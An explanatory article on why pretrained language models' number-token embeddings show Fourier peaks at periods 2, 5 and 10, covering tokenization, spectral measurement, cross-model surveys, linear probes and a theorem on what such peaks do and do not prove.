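# Periodic Fourier components in pretrained language models' number embeddings

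## Number tokens, embeddings and how to measure a period

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a learned vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In many models, a short number such as 7 or 348 is a single token. The sequence of these number vectors in numerical order contains components that rise and fall, repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported such components in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, and later work found them in many other models.

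The pattern emerges during training without anyone designing it. Why does training on ordinary text produce it? When do models trained from scratch only on arithmetic fail to develop it? Do models use it when they calculate? Researchers have also built number vectors by hand from sines and cosines, which raises the question of what we can infer from those designs about the learned vectors.

### How numbers become tokens

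Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Mistral AI's *Tokenizer*, a page of developer documentation, works through a text containing "low", "lower" and "lowest". First "l" and "o" merge into "lo", then "lo" and "w" merge into "low", and "lower" ends up as "low" and "er".

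GPT-2's vocabulary arose in this way, with no special rule for digits. Small numbers are common in web text, so their digits merged early. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a blog post, counted 916 single-token numbers among the first 10,000, including every number from 0 to 520 and the years 1930 to 2020. The unbroken run stops at 520 only because the digits of 521 did not appear together often enough to get a token. Coverage above that point is patchy. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 819 single-token numbers below 1,000 in GPT-2. In its successor, GPT-3, 710 has a token but 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). Longer numbers are split inconsistently, so 2249 becomes 2 and 249, while 2250 becomes 22 and 50.

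Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, avoids the gaps. Before any merging, a rule splits each run of digits into pieces of at most three. PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* documentation, which describes one implementation, gives the rule as `\p{N}{1,3}`, meaning one to three numeral characters in a row. Every number from 0 to 999 then has its own token, for exactly 1,000 number tokens. The rule splits from the left, so 2164 becomes 216 and 4, as *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) illustrates.

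As a result, the token 216 sometimes means two hundred and sixteen and sometimes the first digits of a larger number, and the same vector represents both. This makes arithmetic less accurate. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5, which splits numbers the same way, to add numbers of seven to nine digits. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when they inserted commas, which force groups of three counted from the right. Some newer tokenizers group digits from the right by default. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one that splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567.

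Mistral 7B, released in 2023, has one token per digit, so 2164 becomes 2, 1, 6 and 4. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 100 as one token in Llama 3 and four in Mistral (one for the leading space and one for each digit). Both conventions are still in use. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's latest open models and the newer Llamas have tokens of up to three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit.

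### Embeddings and hidden states

A token's embedding is the vector that a model looks up for the token before applying any layers. The embedding of the number n, written e(n), has d entries, called dimensions; d is 1,024 in the models that Fu and colleagues trained for their experiments. An embedding doesn't depend on context, so the token 12 has the same one in a date, a price and a football score.

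Context enters in the layers, of which GPT-2-XL has 48. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every token's position. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already at that position. The running total after a given layer is the hidden state:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

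Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Mistral 7B splits 2164 into four single-digit tokens, and of these only the final 4 has a hidden state that can reflect the whole number. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, therefore use the hidden state at a number's last token. They leave the first few layers out of their averages because the model needs some layers to combine the tokens of a number.

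### The discrete Fourier transform along the number line

To look for periods, one treats the embeddings e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on as a sequence and rewrites it as a sum of waves. This is the discrete Fourier transform. For N numbers, the coefficient at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N−1,

and ν takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, up to (N−1)/N. Frequency here means cycles per step along the number line, so a wave of frequency 1/10 has period 10. The factor exp(−2πiνn) is a point on the unit circle, with coordinates cos(2πνn) and −sin(2πνn), and it turns by a fraction ν of a full circle each time n goes up by one. If the embeddings rise and fall in step with that rotation, the products add up. If they do not, the products point in different directions and mostly cancel.

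Since e(n) is a vector, so is F(ν), with one complex number for each dimension. The power at ν is the sum of the squared magnitudes over all d dimensions. This sum doesn't show which dimensions carry a wave, which matters when interpreting a peak. With the factor 1/√N in front, the power over all frequencies adds up to the total squared length of the embeddings, so the power at each frequency is its share of that total. Because the entries of e(n) are real numbers, the frequencies ν and 1−ν have equal power. A plot therefore needs to run only from 0 to 1/2, and the shortest period it can show is 2.

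A spectral peak is a frequency with clearly more power than its neighbours. Fu and colleagues divide the spectrum by its median, so the value at a typical frequency is about 1. Zhou and colleagues write the transform with sines and cosines instead of complex exponentials and stop at 520, where GPT-2's unbroken run of number tokens ends. Their k-th component has period 520/k, so component 52 has period 10 and component 260 has period 2.

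The power can be computed by hand for the numbers 0 to 9 and a single dimension whose value is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. At frequency 1/2 the wave also alternates between +1 and −1, starting at +1, so all ten products equal 1. They sum to 10, F is 10/√10, or about 3.16, and the power is 10. At frequency 1/5 the wave has the same value at n and n+5, but one of those numbers is even and the other odd, so their products cancel and the power is 0. The power at every other frequency is also 0, because the powers must add up to the sum of the signal's squared values, which is 10, and frequency 1/2 already accounts for all of it.

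### Why one digit gives several periods

Suppose now that some quantity depends only on the last digit, so that it is the same for 7, 17, 27 and every other number ending in 7. Let N be a multiple of 10 and write each number as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit. The sum in the transform then splits into two factors. One involves only the ten values of the quantity. The other is

Σ exp(−2πi · 10ν · m), summed over m = 0, 1, …, N/10 − 1.

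When 10ν is a whole number, every term in this second sum is 1. For every other frequency the terms are spread evenly around the circle and add up to exactly zero, and the power vanishes with them. What survives is frequency 0, which records only the average, and the multiples of 1/10. These are the harmonics of period 10. Frequencies 6/10 to 9/10 mirror 4/10 to 1/10, which leaves five:

| Frequency | Period | On whole numbers, the wave repeats after | So it depends on |
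|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 10 steps | the last digit |
| 2/10 | 5 | 5 steps | the remainder after division by 5 |
| 3/10 | 3.33 | 10 steps | the last digit |
| 4/10 | 2.5 | 5 steps | the remainder after division by 5 |
| 5/10 | 2 | 2 steps | even or odd |

Zhou and colleagues found a period of 2.5 alongside 2, 5 and 10. No two whole numbers are 2.5 apart, but two cycles of the wave take five steps, so this component also marks the remainder after division by 5, as the table shows.

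A single feature can produce peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For example, a dimension could be 1 for the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 and 0 for the rest. At each frequency that is a multiple of 1/10, its hundred nonzero terms have the same phase, so F has magnitude 100/√1000 and the power is 10. The plot shows five peaks of equal height, at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, though the dimension only detects a final 7. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in a real model may likewise show only that the embeddings vary with the last digit.

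The rule limits where power can appear, but a harmonic it allows may still be weak or missing. An even/odd signal, for example, depends on the last digit but has power only at period 2. Zhou and colleagues do not list 3.33 among the outstanding periods of GPT-2-XL's embeddings, but they find a period of about 3.3 in the outputs of the model's later layers after training it further on multiplication, so this harmonic can appear too.

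Real embeddings cannot depend on the last digit alone, or the model could not tell 7 from 17. Fu and colleagues prove that the power at all frequencies other than multiples of 1/10, divided by N, exactly equals the average squared distance between an embedding and the mean embedding of all numbers with the same last digit. The power between the harmonics therefore comes from differences among numbers that share a last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27.

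The tens digit repeats every 100 numbers, so by the same argument it can have power only at periods that divide 100 into whole cycles: 100, 50, 33.3, 25, 20 and so on. It also stays constant through each run of ten numbers, such as 40 to 49, and a wave of period 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 or 2 sums to zero over such a run. The tens digit therefore adds no power at the periods in the table and cannot cause a peak at 10. Most of its power is at long periods. For a dimension that detects a 7 in the tens place, the power at period 20 is about 42% of the power at period 100, and the power at period 11.1 is about 1%. Peaks from the tens digit are harder to recognise because anything that grows smoothly with the number also has its power at long periods.

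This is why spectra of embedding tables come from models like GPT-2 and Llama 3. Mistral 7B has only ten digit tokens. With N = 10, the transform's only frequencies are multiples of 1/10, so even ten random vectors would put all their power there.

### Linear probes, held-out numbers and Cohen's kappa

A spectrum adds up power over the whole table. A probe tests whether a simple procedure can recover a number's remainder after division by some T from that number's vector alone. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and for T = 2 it shows whether the number is even or odd. Numbers with the same remainder form a remainder class.

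The linear probe that Fu and colleagues use is logistic regression. For each of the T classes it learns one weight for every dimension of the embedding, plus a constant. Multiplying the weights by the entries of e(n) and adding the constant gives a score for each class, and the highest score wins. (Levy and Geva rely mainly on a circular probe, which maps the vector to a point on a circle and reads the digit from the angle.)

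With 1,000 numbers in 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can in general reproduce any labelling, even a random one, so its accuracy on the numbers used to fit it means very little. It has to be tested on held-out numbers. Fu and colleagues divide the numbers into ten parts, fit the probe on nine, test it on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. They repeat this with three random seeds and average the 30 results. If 347 is in the test part, the probe can place it among the numbers ending in 7 only if 347's embedding shares something with those of 7, 17 and 27 that the embeddings of numbers with other endings lack.

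Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across values of T, because guessing gets half the answers right for T = 2 and a tenth for T = 10. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With classes of equal size,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, or 100%. One of the models that Fu and colleagues trained on web text, with about 300 million parameters, reached κ = 85.4% for the last digit. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 86.9%, since (0.869 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.854. The same accuracy on the even/odd question would give only (0.869 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 74%. Kappa can also fall below zero, when a probe does worse on the held-out numbers than guessing would; for remainders after division by 7, GPT-2's embeddings give −9.4%.

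## Which models show peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Most surveys of number embeddings repeat, with small changes, a measurement that Zhou and colleagues made on GPT-2-XL. They took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520, applied a Fourier transform to each dimension separately, and combined the results into one magnitude for each frequency. The magnitudes peak at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

The published plot comes from a copy of GPT-2-XL that was fine-tuned (trained further) on addition problems, so we can't tell from the plot alone whether ordinary text or the addition problems produced the peaks. Two other results suggest that text did. Zhou and colleagues found similar peaks in other pretrained models, and when they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same addition problems, its embeddings had no peaks at short periods.

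They also plotted GPT-2's number embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together, and sorted them into ten clusters. The numbers grouped by size and by whether they were multiples of 10. A dimension that only marks multiples of 10 would, like one that marks numbers ending in 7, have a peak at period 3.33 as high as its other peaks, but 3.33 is not among the four outliers. The spectrum must therefore reflect more than the separation of multiples of 10 from other numbers.

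### How the length of the sequence affects the peaks

Because the transform's frequencies are multiples of 1/N, they include 1/10 exactly only when N is a multiple of 10. With 521 values the closest available frequency is 52/521. A wave of period 10 then puts most of its power there and spreads the rest over other frequencies, an effect known as leakage. If x is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest available one, in units of 1/N, the peak keeps a fraction of about (sin πx / πx)² of its height. The shorter periods suffer most:

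| Period | Nearest frequency with 521 values | x | Power at that frequency, relative to an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52/521 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 5 | 104/521 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 2.5 | 208/521 | 0.4 | 57% |
| 2 | 260/521 | 0.5 | 41% |

Zhou and colleagues avoid nearly all of this because their periods of 520/k include all four exactly, even though they use 521 numbers. The extra number causes a slight double count, because every wave in their set has the same value at 0 and at 520. For a dimension that detects a final 0, the sum is 53 at each harmonic of period 10 and 1 at every other frequency, so the power at a peak is still 2,809 times the power elsewhere.

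Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran into the problem with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They transformed the hidden states after the first layer instead of the embeddings, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for numerical tasks. The spectrum had peaks at 2, 5 and 10 with 360 numbers, but the peak at 2 disappeared with 361. The table explains much of this change. Since 361 also ends in 1, the same percentages apply, and the period-2 wave loses more than half its height while the period-10 wave loses almost nothing. They call this sensitivity a limitation of the method, and kept period 2 in their account of GPT-J because of separate experiments on how the model adds.

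They were more cautious about long periods. In GPT-J, values along the direction in which the vectors vary most break sharply at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. Such a break adds power at long periods, just as a steady trend does. They included a period of 100 partly because its magnitude was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The second reason is an assumption they brought to the data.

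### The survey across architectures

GPT-2 and GPT-J are both Transformers, the architecture in which attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues asked whether the peaks depend on it. They compared four kinds of system:

| Kind | Examples | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 | Next-token prediction, with attention to earlier tokens |
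| Other language models | Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM, Kimi-Linear | Next-token prediction, mainly through a running summary of fixed size |
| Word vectors | GloVe, FastText | Which words occur near each other |
| Raw counts | Number tokens in a training corpus | How often each number occurs |

All the models covered here have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They range in size from GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are the easiest to analyze because they have tokens for 1,000 consecutive numbers. Mamba-2.8B has tokens for only 877 of those numbers, and the gaps complicate a transform that assumes evenly spaced values.

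The peaks don't require attention, since Mamba has none, or next-token prediction, since GloVe wasn't trained to continue a text. FastText is weaker evidence because it can build a word's vector partly from shorter strings of characters inside the word, so two numbers with similar spelling may have similar vectors for that reason alone. GloVe and the language models have a separate vector for each token, so shared spelling doesn't directly make their vectors similar.

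Fu and colleagues replaced each number's embedding with a single value, its raw count in the corpus. The Fourier transform of that sequence has the same peaks, although no learning is involved. Peaks in a model's embeddings could therefore come from how common each number is, even if the model has learned nothing about digits.

The survey divides each spectrum by its median, so its plots don't show a peak's share of the total power. Two models can have equally high peaks on this scale even if periodic components make up very different shares of their embeddings.

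### Do different models favour the same frequencies?

Different models' embeddings could have peaks at the same three periods but be otherwise unrelated. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the embeddings of eight models agree. The models came from three families: Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

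One of their measures is representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience that compares the relations between embeddings within each model. The embeddings' entries can't be compared directly across models, because dimension 5 in one model has nothing to do with dimension 5 in another, and the models may have different numbers of dimensions. For 1,000 numbers, the analysis computes the similarity of each of the 499,500 pairs in both models. The score is high when the two lists of similarities correlate, meaning that pairs that are similar in one model also tend to be similar in the other.

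A high score might reflect something that all tokens share, so Štefánik and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 random tokens that occur in every model's vocabulary. Numbers scored higher than the random tokens for every pair of models. Agreement was weaker for some models, especially in the Phi family.

This measure is weak evidence about periods, however, because any shared arrangement of the numbers raises it, and that arrangement could be by size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between number representations in Llama 3 8B with distances between the numbers' logarithms. At the layers with the best match, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, against 0.51 to 0.69 for plain numerical differences. Two models could thus score well simply because both place 800 and 900 close together and 1 and 9 far apart.

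However, Cacioli's result is not evidence against periodic components. It concerns hidden states and rests on 26 test numbers between 1 and 1,000. Of the 17 numbers that are 10 or larger, 16 end in 0 (the exception is 15). A wave of period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at all 16, so the test could hardly have detected one.

Štefánik and colleagues' other measure compares frequencies directly. They first applied principal component analysis, which replaces a model's dimensions with the directions along which its vectors vary most. They then took the Fourier transform of the result along the number line, ranked the frequencies by magnitude and kept the top k. To score two models' similarity, they divided the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one of them, so identical lists score 1. If one model's top three periods were 2, 5 and 10 and another's were 5, 10 and 100,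 the lists would share two of four periods, for a score of 0.5.

Štefánik and colleagues chose k = 63 because it was the largest k at which every pair of models scored 1, so the perfect score at 63 is a product of the selection. Their finding is that perfect agreement extends this far down the ranking. Chance would not produce this, since two lists of 63 drawn at random from 500 frequencies would score about 0.07 on average.

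The random tokens did not reach this level of agreement, but they also favour a handful of common frequencies. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the sampling of these tokens causes this, since a token has to be fairly common to appear in several vocabularies. Beyond k of about 250, random tokens agree better than numbers do. In the number embeddings, a few frequencies hold much of the magnitude, and the ranking of the rest is mostly noise. The magnitude is spread much more evenly for random tokens.

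The overlap score also gives all 63 places equal weight. Period 10 has only five harmonics, so most of the shared frequencies must lie outside that group, and the score would not change if one model had a much larger peak at period 2 than another. The score supports the claim that the same set of waves is prominent in these models, but not that the waves have the same relative strengths.

### The exception of OLMo 2 32B

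OLMo 2 32B lacks most of the shared structure that Štefánik and colleagues describe as almost perfectly universal. In an earlier paper, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues examined Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When they plotted the main directions of variation along the number line, most models showed regular waves, but OLMo 2 32B showed little regularity. The weakest frequencies in its spectrum are also noticeably stronger than in the other models, so any peaks rise from a higher background.

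OLMo 2 32B is nevertheless good at arithmetic. Kadlčík and colleagues asked models to add two numbers below 500 and to subtract numbers below 1,000, with no worked examples in the prompt. The error rates for the OLMo 2 family were:

| Model | Regular waves in the embeddings | Errors in addition | Errors in subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | yes | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | yes | 1.12% | 0.36% |
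| OLMo 2 13B | yes | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | little sign of them | 0.05% | 0.37% |

The smallest of the four models has the regular pattern but gets more than a fifth of the additions wrong, while the largest lacks it and makes the fewest addition errors. Size confounds the comparison, since larger models generally calculate better and their layers can do more with an irregular embedding. Even so, a clearly periodic embedding table is not enough for accurate arithmetic and, on this evidence, is not required for it.

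The later claim of universality does not account for OLMo 2 32B. Štefánik and colleagues did not test this model because hardware limits led them to exclude models above 30 billion parameters. They found agreement across the eight models they tested, but "universal" is too strong a word when there is a known exception.

Size alone doesn't explain the exception. Llama 3 70B is more than twice as large and has regular waves, and DeepSeek-V3 is about twenty times as large and has the usual peaks. Model family doesn't explain it either, because the smaller OLMo 2 models fit the pattern.

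The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues add up power over all dimensions and look for frequencies that rise above the median. Kadlčík and colleagues reduce the embeddings to 128 principal components and take each frequency's largest contribution to any component. A raised background makes a spectrum look irregular on Kadlčík's measure but doesn't necessarily remove the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 on Fu's. Fu and colleagues didn't include an OLMo model in their survey, but the weights of OLMo 2 32B are public, so running their transform on its 1,000 number embeddings would show whether it lacks the peaks or has weaker ones.

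### Languages and numeral systems

All of these spectra describe numerals written with the digits 0 to 9, and most come from models trained mainly on English. Štefánik and colleagues list this as a limitation. Chinese and Japanese group large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, and writers use Chinese characters for numbers as well as digits. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-Linear come from Chinese companies, which widens the range of training text somewhat, but the survey covers only their tokens for ordinary digits.

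*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) translates 336 arithmetic expressions from ordinary digits into 20 other numeral scripts and tests nine language models on them, but it examines the models' answers and not their embeddings. Most of these scripts are also base 10. If a model's vocabulary has enough number tokens in one of them, a spectrum of those tokens' embeddings would show whether the peaks follow the decimal system or depend on patterns specific to text with ordinary digits. Testing whether the peaks depend on base 10 itself is harder, because people write almost all numbers in base 10. Fu and colleagues' evidence on other bases comes from models they trained only on addition.

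## What a peak in the spectrum does and does not prove

A peak at period 10 shows that the number embeddings have power at that period, but it does not prove that the model has grouped numbers by last digit, with 7, 17 and 27 close together and 8, 18 and 28 somewhere else. Fu and colleagues prove that without power at the harmonics of period 10, the classes of numbers with the same last digit all have the same mean embedding. They also show that no amount of power at these harmonics guarantees that a linear probe can identify the last digit much better than by guessing.

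### Harmonic power and the distance between class means

Take N numbers, with N divisible by T, and sort them into T remainder classes of equal size. Let μ_r be the mean embedding of the class with remainder r, and μ the mean of all N embeddings. Two matrices describe how the embeddings are arranged:

S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T classes

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, summed over all n, where r is the remainder of n

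S_B, the between-class scatter, describes how far apart the class means are and in which directions. S_W, the within-class scatter, describes the spread of numbers around their own class mean. The trace of either matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries and gives an average squared distance without the directions.

Now let Φ_T be the total power at the harmonics 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. The theorem rests on the identity

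Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N.

To see why, look at the factor exp(−2πiℓn/T) in the transform at frequency ℓ/T. It has the same value for every number in a remainder class, so one can add up the embeddings class by class before multiplying:

F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) · Σ μ_r · exp(−2πiℓr/T), summed over r.

The right-hand side now depends only on the class means. It is a Fourier transform of T vectors, which preserves total squared length up to a fixed factor, so the power at the harmonics matches the squared distances between the class means and μ. The rest of the power comes from the spread within classes, Tr(S_W).

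Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues then has two parts:

- **Necessity.** If Φ_T = 0, then S_B = 0, and no linear probe can classify n by its remainder above chance.
- **Insufficiency.** For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier with T classes has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

A peak therefore proves that the class means differ by more than expected from the background. The comparison with the background matters because Φ_T is almost never zero. If the embeddings of 1,000 numbers were random vectors, the nine harmonics of period 10 would still hold about 9/999, or 0.9%, of the power above frequency 0. Φ_10 also includes the power at periods 2 and 5, so it can be large in a model that only distinguishes even numbers from odd ones.

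### Equal means and linear classifiers

The necessity part is true of the probe that Fu and colleagues use, but not of every linear classifier. When Φ_T = 0, all class means coincide. In *LEACE*, a paper on removing a chosen concept from embeddings, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that if all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant one, for any loss that is convex in the predictor's score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Since the score is linear, the average score is the score of the class mean, which is the same for every class. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so on such data it gives every number the same score.

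Accuracy is not a convex loss, though. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 0 and 3, while 1, 3 and 5 all have the embedding 1. Both classes have mean 1, so the power at period 2 is zero, and logistic regression gives every number a 50% chance of being even. Yet the rule "even below 0.5, odd above" gets five of the six right. If there are 1,000 numbers, with 499 even numbers at 0, the last one at 500 and all the odd numbers at 1, the same rule makes only one mistake, while logistic regression still gives every number a 50% chance. Logistic regression doesn't find the rule because its loss grows with the size of an error, so the loss on the one outlier outweighs the gains on all the other numbers.

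He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make the same distinction for embeddings of medical images, where a fully fitted logistic probe outputs a constant but other linear scores can still carry information. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a related gap between loss and accuracy. A binary classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, but nearly the same loss as one that always gives both labels equal probability.

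A probe can score below chance on held-out numbers. If the even number at 3 is left out, the remaining even numbers lie at 0 and the odd ones at 1, so the fitted probe labels the point at 3 as odd. A similar effect may explain the negative kappas for remainders after division by 7. None of this undermines the published probe results, which come from logistic regression, but "no linear probe" in the theorem should read "no linear probe fitted with a convex loss".

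### Harmonic power without separable remainders

To prove the insufficiency part, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single dimension:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋.

Here n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T, ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of complete blocks of T numbers before n, and A and B are positive constants. For T = 5, the number 13 has remainder 3 and two complete blocks before it, so its embedding is 3A + 2B.

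When T = 5, N = 25 and A = 1, every class contains one number from each block, so the B term shifts all five class means equally. The means are 1 apart, so Tr(S_B) = 2 and Φ_5 = 50 for any value of B.

A linear classifier's accuracy, in contrast, depends heavily on B. At B = 0.1, the numbers with remainder 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with remainder 1 lie between 1 and 1.4, and so on, and a linear classifier gets all 25 right. Once B exceeds (T−1)A, which is 4 here, each block ends before the next one begins, so the remainders along the line repeat the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

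A linear classifier can label at most 9 of the 25 numbers in this sequence correctly, or 36%. It gives each class a score that is a straight-line function of e(n), and which of the five lines is highest can change at most four times. The classifier therefore divides the sequence into at most five intervals, each with one label. Any five consecutive numbers within an interval include exactly one with the right remainder, and each of the four boundaries can add at most one more correct answer, so at most 5 + 4 = 9 are correct. A classifier reaches 9 by labeling 0 to 5 as remainder 0, 6 to 11 as remainder 1, 12 to 17 as remainder 2, 18 to 23 as remainder 3, and 24 as remainder 4.

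For general N and T, the limit is (N/T + T − 1)/N. When T = 5, the limit with 25 numbers is 36% (κ = 20%), well above the 20% expected from guessing, but with 1,000 numbers it falls to 20.4%.

### Whether such a peak would be visible

The theorem concerns total harmonic power, and total power can be large without any peak. Multiplying every embedding by 10 raises Φ_T a hundredfold and changes nothing about the arrangement. What a reader sees in a plot is how far the harmonics stand above their neighbours, and for this construction one can work that out exactly. Rewrite the embedding as

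e(n) = (B/T) · n + (A − B/T) · (n mod T).

The transform of the straight line n has magnitude √N / (2 sin πν) at every frequency ν above 0. The sawtooth n mod T has the same magnitude at the harmonics and zero everywhere else. Adding the two gives a magnitude of A√N / (2 sin πν) at the harmonics and (B/T)√N / (2 sin πν) at all other frequencies. The harmonics therefore stand above the surrounding curve only if B is less than TA. For T = 5, N = 25 and A = 1:

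| B | Order of the remainders on the line | Power at a harmonic, relative to the surrounding curve | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | five separate groups | 2,500 times | 100% |
| 4.5 | fully interleaved | 1.23 times | 36% |
| 5 | fully interleaved | equal, no peak | 36% |
| 10 | fully interleaved | a quarter, a dip | 36% |

At B = 5, each number's embedding is the number itself, so the embeddings form a straight line, which has no period. Peaks and full interleaving occur together only when B is between (T−1)A and TA. Even then, the power at a harmonic is at most (T/(T−1))² times that of the surrounding curve, which is 1.56 times for T = 5 and 1.23 times for T = 10. The proof therefore does not strictly show that a tall peak can occur when a probe fails.

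The construction itself does show it, however, because full interleaving is more than one needs. The numbers in a remainder class lie B apart, so an interval of length L contains at most L/B + 1 of them. Adding this up over the T intervals of a linear classifier limits its accuracy to

1/T + (T−1)(1 + A/B)/N.

With 1,000 numbers, T = 10 and B = 2.1A, neighbouring blocks overlap heavily. Each harmonic has about 23 times the power of the surrounding curve, which would be an obvious peak in any plot, but no linear classifier can get more than 11.4% of the last digits right.

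### Why the direction of the spread matters

In an online summary of their paper, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on independent axes. The counterexample fails in that version because a probe can read the remainder from the A axis alone with perfect accuracy, however large B is. It works only if the two terms share one line, as they do in the proof.

When power is summed over dimensions, the version on separate axes has the same power at every frequency above 0 as the version on a single line. This is because the remainder term has power only at the harmonics and the block term has power only at the other frequencies. Two sets of embeddings can therefore have identical spectra even though the best accuracy is 36% for one and 100% for the other.

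Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating groups, takes direction into account. It looks for the direction v along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within classes, and so maximises the ratio vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v. The largest possible value is λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), the largest eigenvalue of that matrix product. Fu and colleagues bound it from both sides:

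Φ_T / (N · (T−1) · λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / (N · λ_min(S_W)).

λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the within-class variances along the noisiest and the quietest direction. Their ratio is the condition number of S_W, written cond(S_W), and the upper bound is (T−1) · cond(S_W) times the lower one. If the spread within classes is about the same in all directions, the condition number is close to 1 and harmonic power is a fair guide to separability. If some directions are far noisier than others, everything depends on which of them carry the periodic signal.

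Suppose T = 2, the two class means are 1 apart, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.1 along one axis and 1 along the other, so the within-class covariance has a condition number of 100. The spectrum is the same whichever axis the means differ along, but the choice of axis affects how well a linear probe can separate the classes. If the means differ along the low-variance axis, the Fisher ratio is 0.25/0.01 = 25 and the means are ten standard deviations apart, so a probe makes almost no errors. If they differ along the high-variance axis, the ratio is 0.25, and the best linear probe classifies about 69% of examples correctly when the classes are bell-shaped.

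The bound requires S_W to be invertible, but 1,000 numbers in ten classes can vary within those classes in at most 990 independent directions, and the models that Fu and colleagues trained have 1,024 dimensions, so one first has to project the embeddings onto a smaller space. The Fisher ratio also measures separation only along the best direction, while telling ten digits apart can take up to nine directions. For example, an embedding that encodes only whether a number is even or odd can have a very large Fisher ratio for T = 10, but a probe would get at most 20% of the last digits right.

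### Three models trained on the same text

This matters mainly because Fu and colleagues found real models that don't have both peaks and separable remainders. They trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The models included a Transformer, Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text), and an LSTM (a recurrent design from 1997). The last row of the table is for raw token counts.

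| Source of the values | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for even/odd | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | near 0 | near 0 |
| Raw token counts | yes | near 0 | near 0 |

The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer, so ranking the models by the height of that peak would put the LSTM, which fails the probe, ahead of the Transformer, which does best. But the LSTM's Fisher ratio is about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's. The condition number of the LSTM's within-class scatter is 8,569, so for T = 10 the upper bound is about 77,000 times the lower bound. With bounds that far apart, harmonic power is almost useless for predicting what a probe will find.

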